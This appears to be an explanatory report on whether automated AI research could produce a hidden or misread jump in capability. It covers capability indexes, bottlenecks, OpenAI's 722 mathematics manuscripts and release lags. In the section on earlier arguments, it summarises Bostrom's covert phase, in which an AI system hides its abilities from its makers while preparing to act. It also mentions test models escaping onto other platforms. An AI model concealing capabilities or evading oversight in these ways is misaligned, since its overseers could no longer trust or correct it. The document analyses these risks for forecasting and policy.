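# Whether a sudden jump in AI research would be hidden or mistaken for ordinary scientific progress

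## What a jump in AI research would consist of, and who could observe it

Research automation is the use of AI systems to do AI research and development, from helping a human programmer to carrying out whole projects. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable AI models and now use them to help build the next ones. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems already write most of the code inside such companies, and they think the possibility of full automation within a few years is worth taking seriously. Their co-authors include senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic.

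If this practice sped AI research up sharply, people outside the company could miss it. The change could stay out of sight, either because the company hid it on purpose or because it happened in models and methods that no outsider works with. Or it could appear in public as better models with better test scores, and observers could attribute it to something else, such as more computing power, a good new idea, or the fast progress the field has made for years. Access to the company's records would end concealment but might not settle the cause. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, examined internal data at Anthropic, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) still describes much of the confidential evidence as open to several plausible interpretations.

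### From research work to public knowledge

AI research starts with the labour of people and AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own), who use computing power, or "compute", to run experiments. Some experiments yield better methods, such as a cheaper way to train or a better source of training data. An AI company trains a model with those methods, uses it internally, and perhaps releases it some months later. Outsiders then test the model and judge how fast AI is advancing, based on the scores and their own use.

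Staff see the early links at first hand, but each person sees only a small part. A researcher knows how much of her work she hands to agents but may not know what another team found. Executives see company-wide figures for headcount, compute and spending on agents, along with forecasts for the next model. Rivals know from their own laboratories what such work is like, and they learn some methods from publications and new hires, but they cannot see another company's accounts. Governments see what companies must report by law, and Chan and colleagues judge that current mandatory frameworks either cover internal research use poorly or specify no indicators to report. The public sees the figures that companies choose to publish. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that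 outside observers and policymakers find it hard to judge the rate of progress because most research happens inside the laboratories.

Companies first use their research-capable systems internally, where a model can do useful work long before outsiders have access to it. Chan and colleagues conclude that substantial automation could take place with no outside visibility. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports, based on METR's assessment, that three Anthropic models finished training between July and October 2026 and that Anthropic had released none of them when METR published in early November. The most recent progress, where a jump would first occur, therefore falls within the release lag, the time between a model's completion and its public release.

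Outside evaluators get access to this part of the chain by invitation. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, compute figures and about fifteen interviews with staff, and kept the right to redact what METR published. It also shared a private version of its August 2026 risk report. METR drew on that version and other internal data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The review agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Readers with only the public version had less evidence for checking that judgement.

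Once a model is released, rivals, academics, government institutes and anyone with an account can test it, but people may still not believe that a jump has happened. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay on the automation of AI research, compares the public to a bystander who watches one car pass at 200 miles per hour and another, minutes later, at 300. A follower of motor racing would know that the second speed is close to a record, but the bystander would see only two very fast cars. On this view, a real acceleration might even count against the AI companies, because commentators who had expected a visible break would conclude that automation had brought more of the same.

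### Three shapes of change

Suppose an index of AI capability stands at 150 and normally gains 15 points a year, or 1.25 points a month. In a one-off jump, the index gains 15 points in a single month and then goes back to gaining 1.25 a month. In an acceleration, the rate rises to 30 points a year and stays there. In an intelligence explosion, the rate keeps rising because each generation of AI speeds up the development of the next. The index might gain 20 points in the first year, 40 in the second and 80 in the third.

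| | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend | 165 | 180 | 195 |
| One-off jump | 179 | 194 | 209 |
| Acceleration | 180 | 210 | 240 |
| Intelligence explosion | 170 | 210 | 290 |

After one year, the jump and the acceleration differ by one point. After two years, the acceleration and the explosion have the same score. A single reading at either date would not let an observer tell all the shapes apart, even without measurement error, and real scores contain a good deal of error. The practical consequences differ widely, however. The jump brings every later milestone forward by eleven months and changes nothing else. The acceleration halves the time to each further milestone, and the explosion keeps shortening that time.

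Observers with different data can also disagree about whether a company's progress jumped once or sped up. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi grants that the results of Anthropic's public models alone could be explained by a single jump, at the model Mythos, with the rate of progress otherwise unchanged. He argues that this explanation fails once internal models' scores are added. With those models included, METR estimates that the pace roughly doubled.

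Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as AI-driven progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. Better AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then builds still better systems. They list four frictions that could slow this feedback loop: ideas get harder to find, experiments need compute and data, some tasks resist automation, and some processes, especially long training runs, take time no matter how many researchers are available.

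A simple equation can describe how the loop and the first of these frictions together affect growth. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) starts from dA/dt = kAʳ, where A is capability, k is a constant and r governs how strongly present capability feeds into further growth. Growth is exponential when r equals 1 and slower than exponential when r is between 0 and 1. When r is above 1, A follows a hyperbola that would reach infinity at a finite date, though Ord expects any real process to depart from the equation before then. Chan and colleagues use a closely related quantity, the returns to research effort, which has the same threshold at 1, and cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 from three subfields of AI research. If those values held after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. The estimates rest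 on limited data and a simplified model, and the conditions are demanding.

Ord adds a class of growth that the standard equation leaves out. If dA/dt = A log A, then A rises as a double exponential of time, which outruns every exponential but never reaches a vertical asymptote. If an index gains a fixed number of points for each doubling of the underlying capability, exponential growth plots as a straight line, and Ord's double exponential is the last row of the table, where the yearly gain doubles each year. To produce a vertical asymptote, the generation time, which is how long one trip around the feedback loop takes, would have to shrink rapidly towards zero. Frontier training runs can currently take three months or more. Unless companies find a way around them, even an intelligence explosion would appear on a chart as a curve that steepens over several model generations, without an abrupt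 jump at the start.

### How the two main yardsticks work

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score per model. The research organisation Epoch AI computes it much as examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has an unknown capability C. Each benchmark has an unknown difficulty D and a slope s, which reflects how sharply it separates weak models from strong ones. The expected score is 1/(1 + e^(−s(C − D))), so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should get half marks. Epoch AI finds the values of C, D and s that best fit all the known scores together. Because many models share some tests, this method can place a 2023 model and a 2026 model on one scale even if those two have almost no tests in common.

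Epoch AI sets the scale's zero point and the size of a point by assigning fixed values to two reference models. These are conventions, so fifteen points does not mean fifteen per cent. Anthropic's version, the AECI, also covers the company's internal models, which is why Anthropic and METR could plot a curve that nobody else could.

Neither index shows what caused a change in it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted different curves to four measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted data held back from the fit. Three of the four measures gave strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Human researchers have always found new methods like this one, and scores would have risen in the same way if an AI system had found it.

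METR's time horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes human experts. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains the original construction. METR pooled three sets of tasks, ranging from 66 short software steps that take a person one to thirty seconds to research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours, and timed human experts on them. A model then attempts the tasks, and METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to its success rate against the human time. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. The 80 per cent horizon comes from the same curve and is much shorter. Neither figure measures how long the model itself works, which may be a few minutes on a task that takes a person a day.

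The fit needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it passes, and strong models are failing fewer and fewer of them. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026. METR's central estimate for it was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, so the apparent speed-up in those months could have been noise. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving fast in public models and getting harder to measure.

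Critics also doubt that the tasks resemble real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that a computer can score every task automatically, that no task involves other agents, and that the human times come from a small and unrepresentative group. These objections matter less for judging whether the pace has changed, because a benchmark that overstates every model's horizon by the same factor still gives the right doubling time. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from real work inside OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons than the benchmark trend implies, and that the gap is growing. This objection is more serious because, if he is right, the chart exaggerates how fast horizons are growing as well as how long they are.

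### Earlier arguments about whether anyone would notice

The statistician I. J. Good introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965. In the passage that Ord quotes, Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is such an activity, so the machine could design better machines, and human intelligence "would be left far behind". The current loop, in which AI helps develop AI, began with coding assistants rather than a machine of that kind, so it has no obvious starting date for an observer to watch for.

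Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes a slow takeoff, over decades or centuries, from a moderate one over months or years and a fast one over minutes, hours or days. Bostrom argued that in a fast takeoff, people might notice nothing unusual until the outcome was beyond their control. He also described a covert phase, in which an AI system that has surpassed its makers hides its abilities from them while it prepares to act. This differs from corporate secrecy because the company's own staff and executives would not know either. A company with thousands of employees and enormous data centres can hardly hide that it does AI research, but it can far more easily hide how fast that research advances. Bostrom's covert phase would require only that the people reading the internal figures trust the systems that produce them.

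Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that open evidence might not help much either. He cited an experiment in which smoke seeped into a room where students were filling in forms. Three quarters of the students who sat alone reported the smoke, compared with only a tenth of those seated with two people who had been told to ignore it. In a passage excerpted in Isegoria's *What's a fire alarm for?*, Yudkowsky wrote that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but is useful because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He argued that no event would serve as such an alarm for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking.

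He added that major technologies have often seemed decades away five years before they arrived, sometimes even to the people who built them. Wilbur Wright later said he had told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off. These examples are selective. Experts also have a long record of announcing imminent AI breakthroughs that failed to come, which gives a sceptical public some reason not to react to the next announcement.

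In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave the main argument for expecting the approach to extremely capable AI to be visible. He argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build it first, and that a slightly worse version of an extremely capable AI would already transform the economy. He made this testable by predicting that world output will complete a doubling over four years before it first doubles within one. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, which would be hard to overlook. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* puts Christiano's probability of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

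Christiano's test also depends on companies releasing their systems. AI raises world output only after a company has sold a system and customers have reorganised their work around it, and both take time. The slightly worse version may well come first, as he predicted, but be used only inside the company, to help build its successor.

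## Why counts of papers, code and discoveries do not show the pace of research

An outsider who wants to know whether AI research has sped up will probably start by counting the papers, proofs, code, methods and trained models it produces. These counts can rise when research is no faster, for instance because engineers now write longer programs to do the same job, or because agents produce papers that teach readers nothing new. The counts can also stay flat while research speeds up, because AI companies publish only part of what they find. If a company discovers 40 useful training methods one year and 80 the next, but publishes ten each year, its rate of discovery has doubled while its publication count has stayed the same.

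Even official documents can omit an AI model's contribution to research. In July 2026, OpenAI advertised that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model, Luna, and had saved OpenAI's researchers several weeks. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI's 81-page system card, the technical document on the models' abilities and risks, does not mention this help.

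### How far a faster task speeds up the whole project

Suppose a research project takes one year without AI. AI tools then make a share p of that working time s times faster and leave the rest as it was. The unchanged part still takes 1 − p of a year, and the faster part now takes p/s of a year. The project therefore takes (1 − p) + p/s of a year, and the whole is faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

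If coding takes up half of a year-long project and becomes eight times faster, the project takes 0.5 + 0.0625 = 0.5625 of a year, so it is about 1.8 times faster. If the tools speed up 80 per cent of the work by the same factor, the project takes 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 of a year and is about 3.3 times faster. Even if the sped-up work took no time, the project would be only 2 times faster in the first case and 5 times in the second, because the remaining work would take as long as before. The maximum speedup is 1/(1 − p), where p is the share of the work that the tools speed up.

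Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. Anthropic's Marina Favaro and Jack Clark apply it to their own company in *When AI builds itself*, an account of how Anthropic uses its Claude models in its research. They write that as staff pushed more code through the organisation, human review became a new bottleneck.

The share p refers to working time before AI arrived, and it is easy to confuse with the share of code that AI writes. An engineer whose AI tools write 80 per cent of her code may have spent only half her time coding before she had them, and the rest choosing what to build, reading results, reviewing colleagues' work and waiting.

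Much of the waiting in AI research is for computing power. A company cannot buy processors as fast as its agents can propose experiments, so the time a training run takes stays in the unchanged part, even if its code was written faster. Extra experiments can even lengthen that part by adding to the queue for processors. If the remaining 0.2 of a year in the second example becomes 0.4, the project takes half a year and the gain falls from 3.3 times to 2. The same doubling would wipe out the gain in the first example. Agents might also shorten the queue by choosing experiments better or making each one use less computing power. Favaro and Clark treat the speed and number of experiments as the main limit on large-scale progress, and report that Anthropic's staff already have far more ideas than the company can pursue.

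### Code written and software released

Anthropic's best-known output figure is that its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day into the company's codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, after four years in which the number had barely changed. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because line counts measure the quantity of code and are a poor guide to its quality. Its research staff estimate their own gain at about half as much.

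Some of the extra code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the supervising engineer estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. Anthropic is unlikely to have assigned anyone to spend four years on this, so the fixes did not bring its research forward by four years.

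The share of code that AI writes depends heavily on which code one counts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI was writing 90 per cent of the company's code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disagreed, putting the share nearer 50 per cent for merged code and nearer 90 per cent if single-use scripts were included. Anthropic's later figure, for May 2026, was above 80 per cent of merged code.

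AI can write a large share of code without raising output much. Daniotti and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions and ran it on more than 30 million code contributions by 160,000 developers. They estimated that AI wrote about 29 per cent of Python functions in the United States, and that this had raised developers' quarterly contributions by 3.6 per cent.

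*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a mid-sized software company from before most of its developers used AI until AI wrote most of their code. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a shared codebase, which colleagues review before merging. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. It compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and controlled for company-wide trends using colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months.

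Monthly pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 to 44.3. After removing whatever affected all developers in a given month, He and colleagues put the rise at 1.46-fold in their main estimate. Two stricter methods, which compare AI adopters only with people who had not yet adopted it, gave average gains of about 14 and 18 per cent, neither statistically firm. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending per developer on Anthropic's coding agent rose about twentyfold, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold.

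The company's total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 and its pool of reviewers by a factor of 1.5, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an automated reviewer examined rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Developers reversed merged changes no more often than before. The new pull requests were also larger, which suggests that staff had not just split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target. He and colleagues still caution that none of their checks measures how much the added code accomplishes.

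*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) came closer to measuring that. The study combined public activity on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, with Microsoft's records of AI use for more than 100,000 developers. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same calendar week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. The table gives estimates for developers who had adopted all three generations of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. A commit is a recorded bundle of changes, and a release is a version packaged for users.

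| Stage of software production | Output after adoption (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The gain shrinks at every stage. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to human effort that AI cannot easily replace. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output at one stage and human work at the next, which means that when one becomes 10 per cent cheaper relative to the other, the mix shifts towards it by only about 2.5 per cent. The bottleneck formula describes the extreme case in which the mix cannot shift at all.

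Developers released more new apps on most of the four marketplaces in the study, which included Apple's and Google's, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of them. Either the additional apps were poor or users had not yet found them, and the data do not show which.

These figures do not apply directly to AI companies, whose engineers use stronger models and often write code that is never released. Demirer and colleagues had no data on internal software, and code that no customer would download may also improve a training run. But the table still gives reason for caution about Anthropic's eightfold figure, which counts lines of code. Of the measures in the table, lines of code rose the most and are the furthest from a finished product.

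### Papers written by agents

Kirgis and colleagues argue that a paper's acceptance at a conference has become weak evidence of research progress, even though it requires a reviewer's judgement, which a count of lines of code does not. An AI system can produce a paper cheaply, and its developer can submit many and mention only the successes. If each paper had a 20 per cent chance of acceptance, ten submissions would yield at least one success about 89 per cent of the time. Readers can judge a success much better when the developer discloses the number of submissions. The Japanese company Sakana, for example, reported that it entered three papers by its AI Scientist system in a 2025 workshop and that one scored above the acceptance threshold.

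Reviewers also often disagree. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, had two separate committees review the same papers. The committees reached different decisions on about a quarter of them, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the first accepted. More submissions will leave reviewers less time for each. In book publishing, language models tripled the number of new books on Amazon between 2022 and 2025 while average quality declined, according to research that Demirer and colleagues cite.

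Kirgis and colleagues tried a different way to judge whether agents can do research. They took the central question from each of two NeurIPS 2026 submissions that were not yet public, so that the agent could not look up the answer. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when data in tables has drifted away from what a model was built for. For each question, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, GPU credits and open access to the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

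They rejected both papers. The one on personas scored 2 out of 6 and the one on data drift scored 1. The agents had surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and run hundreds of experiments with almost no human help. However, nine of the eleven colleagues who answered a question beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. The agents' initial ideas resembled those of the original authors, but they dropped the most promising ones within hours, based on results from small artificial datasets, and then wrote long papers about what had not worked.

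Kirgis and colleagues traced the failures to five weaknesses:

- poor judgement of what a publishable result requires
- little creativity in the face of criticism
- failure to abandon a dead end and start again
- poor use of time and money, with more than half of the $3,000 left over in both runs
- neglect of instructions as the days went by

AI reviewers had pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts later found, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. A rerun of the data drift question with GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own agent software, had most of the same problems, except that this agent spent its whole budget in just over two days.

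Two failures only loosely limit how often agents would succeed at such work, since an agent that could answer half of all such questions would still fail twice in a row one time in four. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and some of the core team disclosed that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The test did not cover the best system that existed at the time, because Anthropic had restricted what its stronger model Fable 5 could do in AI research. The two cases do show that agents can produce full-length research papers with real experiments and make almost no progress on the question. NeurIPS would have rejected both papers without review for exceeding its nine-page limit, but they would still have added two to a count of manuscripts.

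Agents have done much better on problems with a numerical score. In April 2026 Anthropic reported on a set of Claude agents that studied how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the performance gap they closed between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined working time, using about $18,000 of computing. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

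How much these two results matter depends on what AI progress mostly consists of. Anthropic argues that ideas which change the field arrive years apart, and that most gains come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Kirgis and colleagues concede that they do not know how much of the work at leading companies needs open-ended judgement. If Anthropic is right, agents could speed up its research considerably through thousands of small improvements. Few of these would become papers, so a count of publications would miss most of the speed-up.

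### OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

The largest burst of AI-generated research so far came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI put 722 mathematical manuscripts on GitHub. An internal model had produced most of their content. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that they address 372 problems, so counting problems instead of manuscripts roughly halves the total. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* (International Business Times Australia) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. Those results would cover about 9 per cent of the problems, though the model may have solved others that OpenAI considered too minor to publish.

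The claims included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the answers to certain hard problems, and an answer to a question about operator algebras that had been open since the 1940s. Another manuscript claimed to prove a weakened form of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers. Mathematicians had confirmed none of these results at the time of that report. An independent advisory group that OpenAI consulted about the release had not endorsed them either.

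Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports, citing OpenAI's repository, that OpenAI supplied computer-checked proofs for about 42 per cent of the main results. These proofs were written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step of an argument. OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and accepted that some of the unchecked ones could contain errors.

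The first errors were found within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that it also revised 14 more to repair proofs and clarify assumptions. Accounts differ on whether OpenAI's own audit or outside experts found the problems. These 17 manuscripts are about 2 per cent of the total, but that is weak evidence of the error rate in the rest, because experts need months or years to check a major result. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told *Scientific American* that he expected most of the work to prove correct or repairable, but that he also expected some errors, possibly serious, in the proofs that Lean had not checked.

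A proof also needs to be more than correct to be useful to other mathematicians. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found that one of his favourite problems had been solved but could not understand the paper. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the texts as AI rubbish. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile noticed that the ones he had looked at cited other people's work better, and Michael Douglas of Harvard thought the release marked a new era for mathematics.

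An earlier claim by OpenAI showed that a Lean certificate does not remove the need for human checking. On 8 September the company published a solution to a case of the Navier-Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions and carries a $1 million prize. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that it took about 88 hours to find the solution and 17 hours to formalise and verify it. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem dispute the credit. A month later, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the Lean code did not correspond to the argument in the paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen believes that the code accurately reflects a solution, but a different one from that in the paper, and OpenAI thinks its models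 may have found two distinct proofs.

On 26 October, OpenAI released proofs on two further problems and announced a third result, on the physical theory of Yang and Mills. It withheld the 1,147-page proof of that result until a committee of five physicists had examined it, so at the end of October outsiders could count a major result that they could not read.

A much smaller claim had failed a year earlier for another reason. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had found existing papers that the keeper of a list of such problems had missed. The solutions were correct, but none were new. Errors of this kind are harder to rule out in a release of hundreds of results in specialised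 fields, because Lean cannot check whether a result is new and only somebody who knows the literature of each field can tell.

### What the burst reveals about AI research

OpenAI chose when to publish these results. In August 2026 the company released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a set of results from an internal version of its next major model, Astra. In September it claimed more than 100 solved problems without naming them, and in October it published 372 groups of results at once. One of the three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew is dated 18 September in its file name, nearly three weeks before the October release. A chart of published results would show ten in August, almost none in September and hundreds on a single day in October, regardless of how fast the model found them.

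The size of the burst depends just as much on how many problems OpenAI chose to try. OpenAI estimated that an average result took about as much computing as three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro, its premium product. At that rate the 372 results needed about 1,100 hours, not counting failed attempts. A company can run separate problems in parallel, so it could produce that many results quickly with a model that had not improved since the previous month. Ten times as many suitable problems and ten times the computing would give roughly ten times as many results.

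Mathematics is also unusually well suited to AI. Somebody has usually already stated the open problem, the work needs no laboratory, and Lean can check an argument soon after the model finds it. According to Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката*, of the proofs announced on 26 October, the model produced one on the 16th and another on the 18th, and each had a Lean version a day later. In the bottleneck formula, p is close to 1 for finding a proof. It is lower for AI research, because a new training method must be tested in experiments that occupy scarce processors. A method that works on a small model may also fail on a large one, as happened with the supervision result from Anthropic's agents. Some of OpenAI's results do concern computing, including a claimed disproof of a standard assumption about the minimum time needed to solve certain problems.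 But none is a better way to train a model, and even that disproof would not automatically make any practical program faster.

The manuscripts are better evidence about the model than about the research that led to it. If most of them hold up, OpenAI had an internal model in the autumn of 2026 that could solve problems that had defeated specialists for decades. The proofs don't show how long the research behind that model took, how much computing it used, or whether people or AI systems did most of it. A one-off jump in mathematical ability would have produced the same 722 files as a lasting acceleration of AI research. Outsiders could learn more if OpenAI gave each new model the same 4,000 problems and the same amount of computing, and published the failures along with the successes. Sutherland has already asked for this model's failures.

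## How a company's progress could stay hidden, and what could reveal it

OpenAI chose when to show outsiders its mathematical results, and AI companies can do the same with their models. Some writers on AI risk think a company in the middle of an intelligence explosion might keep it secret, at least for the few months that mattered most.

### The argument for a secret intelligence explosion

A company with a model that can do AI research can rent it to customers or use the same processors to build its next model. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect companies to increasingly favour their own research. AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable staff these companies have. A company that went from hundreds of them to the equivalent of tens of millions could advance so fast that its income from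 selling access would look small by comparison.

Releasing a model also helps rivals, who can use it in their own research and to learn what is possible. Stix and colleagues argue that companies may stop releasing or describing their strongest systems if they expect the first company to reach human-level AI to take most of the market. Rivals may also race less hard if they don't know how far behind they are.

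Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its assessment, saying it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". It still let METR publish its estimate of how fast Anthropic was advancing, but the public learned much less about how it was achieving this. To keep an intelligence explosion secret, a company would have to hide its speed as well. It would have less commercial reason to do that, because fast progress attracts investors and recruits.

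Governments could give a company a stronger motive to hide its progress. A government that saw the technology as a decisive weapon would probably demand secrecy, and a hostile state would have more reason to steal a model if it knew the model could build its own successors. The company might also keep its progress from its own government, fearing that officials would stop the work or take it over.

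People who doubt that a company could hide its progress usually say too many people would know. Others reply that automation reduces the number of people who need to know. If AI agents do most of the research, a small group can direct them while everyone else works on products already on sale. Stix and colleagues describe companies in which only selected teams, or only a few executives, have access to the best model, and suggest that its only users could be other AI systems. Agents do not change employers or talk to journalists, and their owner can read what they write and erase their memories. But they could still expose a secret project. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported incidents in which test versions of their models got onto other organisations' platforms.

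Stix and colleagues illustrate the possible speed with algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little computing a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. They use an estimate that efficiency triples every year, so a result that took 900 units of computing takes 300 a year later. They then suppose that an internal AI system raises the yearly factor from 3 to 9. Efficiency would then triple every six months, since two triplings make a ninefold gain. Stix and colleagues call this a tripling of the rate because the yearly factor has tripled. In the terms used for capability indexes, the pace has only doubled, because each further gain takes half as long.

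Stix and colleagues think an explosion of AI progress inside a company could be "virtually impossible to detect from the outside". New data centres and large chip orders have helped outsiders follow AI progress, but better software could run on processors the company already owned. Their account is a scenario, and they acknowledge that the public knows very little about how companies use their models internally.

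### Why companies have kept releasing models

AI companies need a lot of money, and they raise it partly by showing what they can build. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI was seeking new funding at a valuation of $1.25 trillion when it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. OpenAI advertised that the model beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work, at a fraction of the cost. A company can live on income from older models while it hides its best one, but customers who follow such comparisons will leave if the older models fall behind. The company also loses the chance to learn from how customers would use the newer model.

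A company can raise money without releasing a product. Investors have backed Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, even though it plans to make a safe superintelligence its first and only product. Stix and colleagues infer that the company will probably keep every system it builds before then to itself. That could hide its progress, though its goal is public.

A company that sells shares to the public must also tell buyers about matters that could affect the price. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic, in the filing for its share offering, said it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its own safety policy. Anthropic reaches that threshold when it sees or expects progress at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and automation is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic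 has already crossed it. A private company does not have to publish such a filing, and OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027.

Staff are another obstacle to secrecy. People who leave for rivals take their knowledge with them, and some talk to the press. A company could rely on a small group directing many AI agents only after it had automated its research. Its existing researchers would see the work being handed over, and by the time the company could do without them, hundreds of people would know how far the automation had gone. Management could divide the teams so that few people saw the whole, but that would slow the research because people could no longer build freely on each other's results.

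Sceptics add that few companies have the computing power and talent to attempt an intelligence explosion. If only two or three do, a government worried about such an explosion knows which companies to inspect.

Past releases give the sceptics some support. According to Stix and colleagues, OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, about six months before ChatGPT came out. OpenAI finished Voice Engine, which imitates a speaker's voice, in late 2022 and made it public more than a year later, a delay it presented as caution. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, notes that Anthropic's three unreleased models were better than any the public had seen. By early November 2026, the oldest had gone unreleased for at least three months.

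These few cases show no steady growth in the release lag. The sample is also biased, because the length of a lag is known only after the company releases the model. A model that a company used for two years and never mentioned would not be on the list.

### How quickly the release lag would have to grow

Let C(t) be the capability of a company's best internal model at time t, and L the release lag. The best public model then has capability P(t) = C(t − L), which the best internal model had a time L earlier. Suppose internal capability has been rising at rate r and the rate doubles to 2r.

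If the lag stays constant, the public rate of progress also doubles, but later. With a four-month lag, a doubling that begins in January shows up in public models in May.

To keep public progress at the old rate r after its internal rate doubles to 2r, the company must lengthen the lag between its internal and public models. If the lag grows by L′ years each year, the public models move through only 1 − L′ years of the company's internal history in that year, so public capability rises at 2r(1 − L′). This equals r when L′ = 1/2, so the lag has to grow by six months every year for as long as the company wants to hide the doubling.

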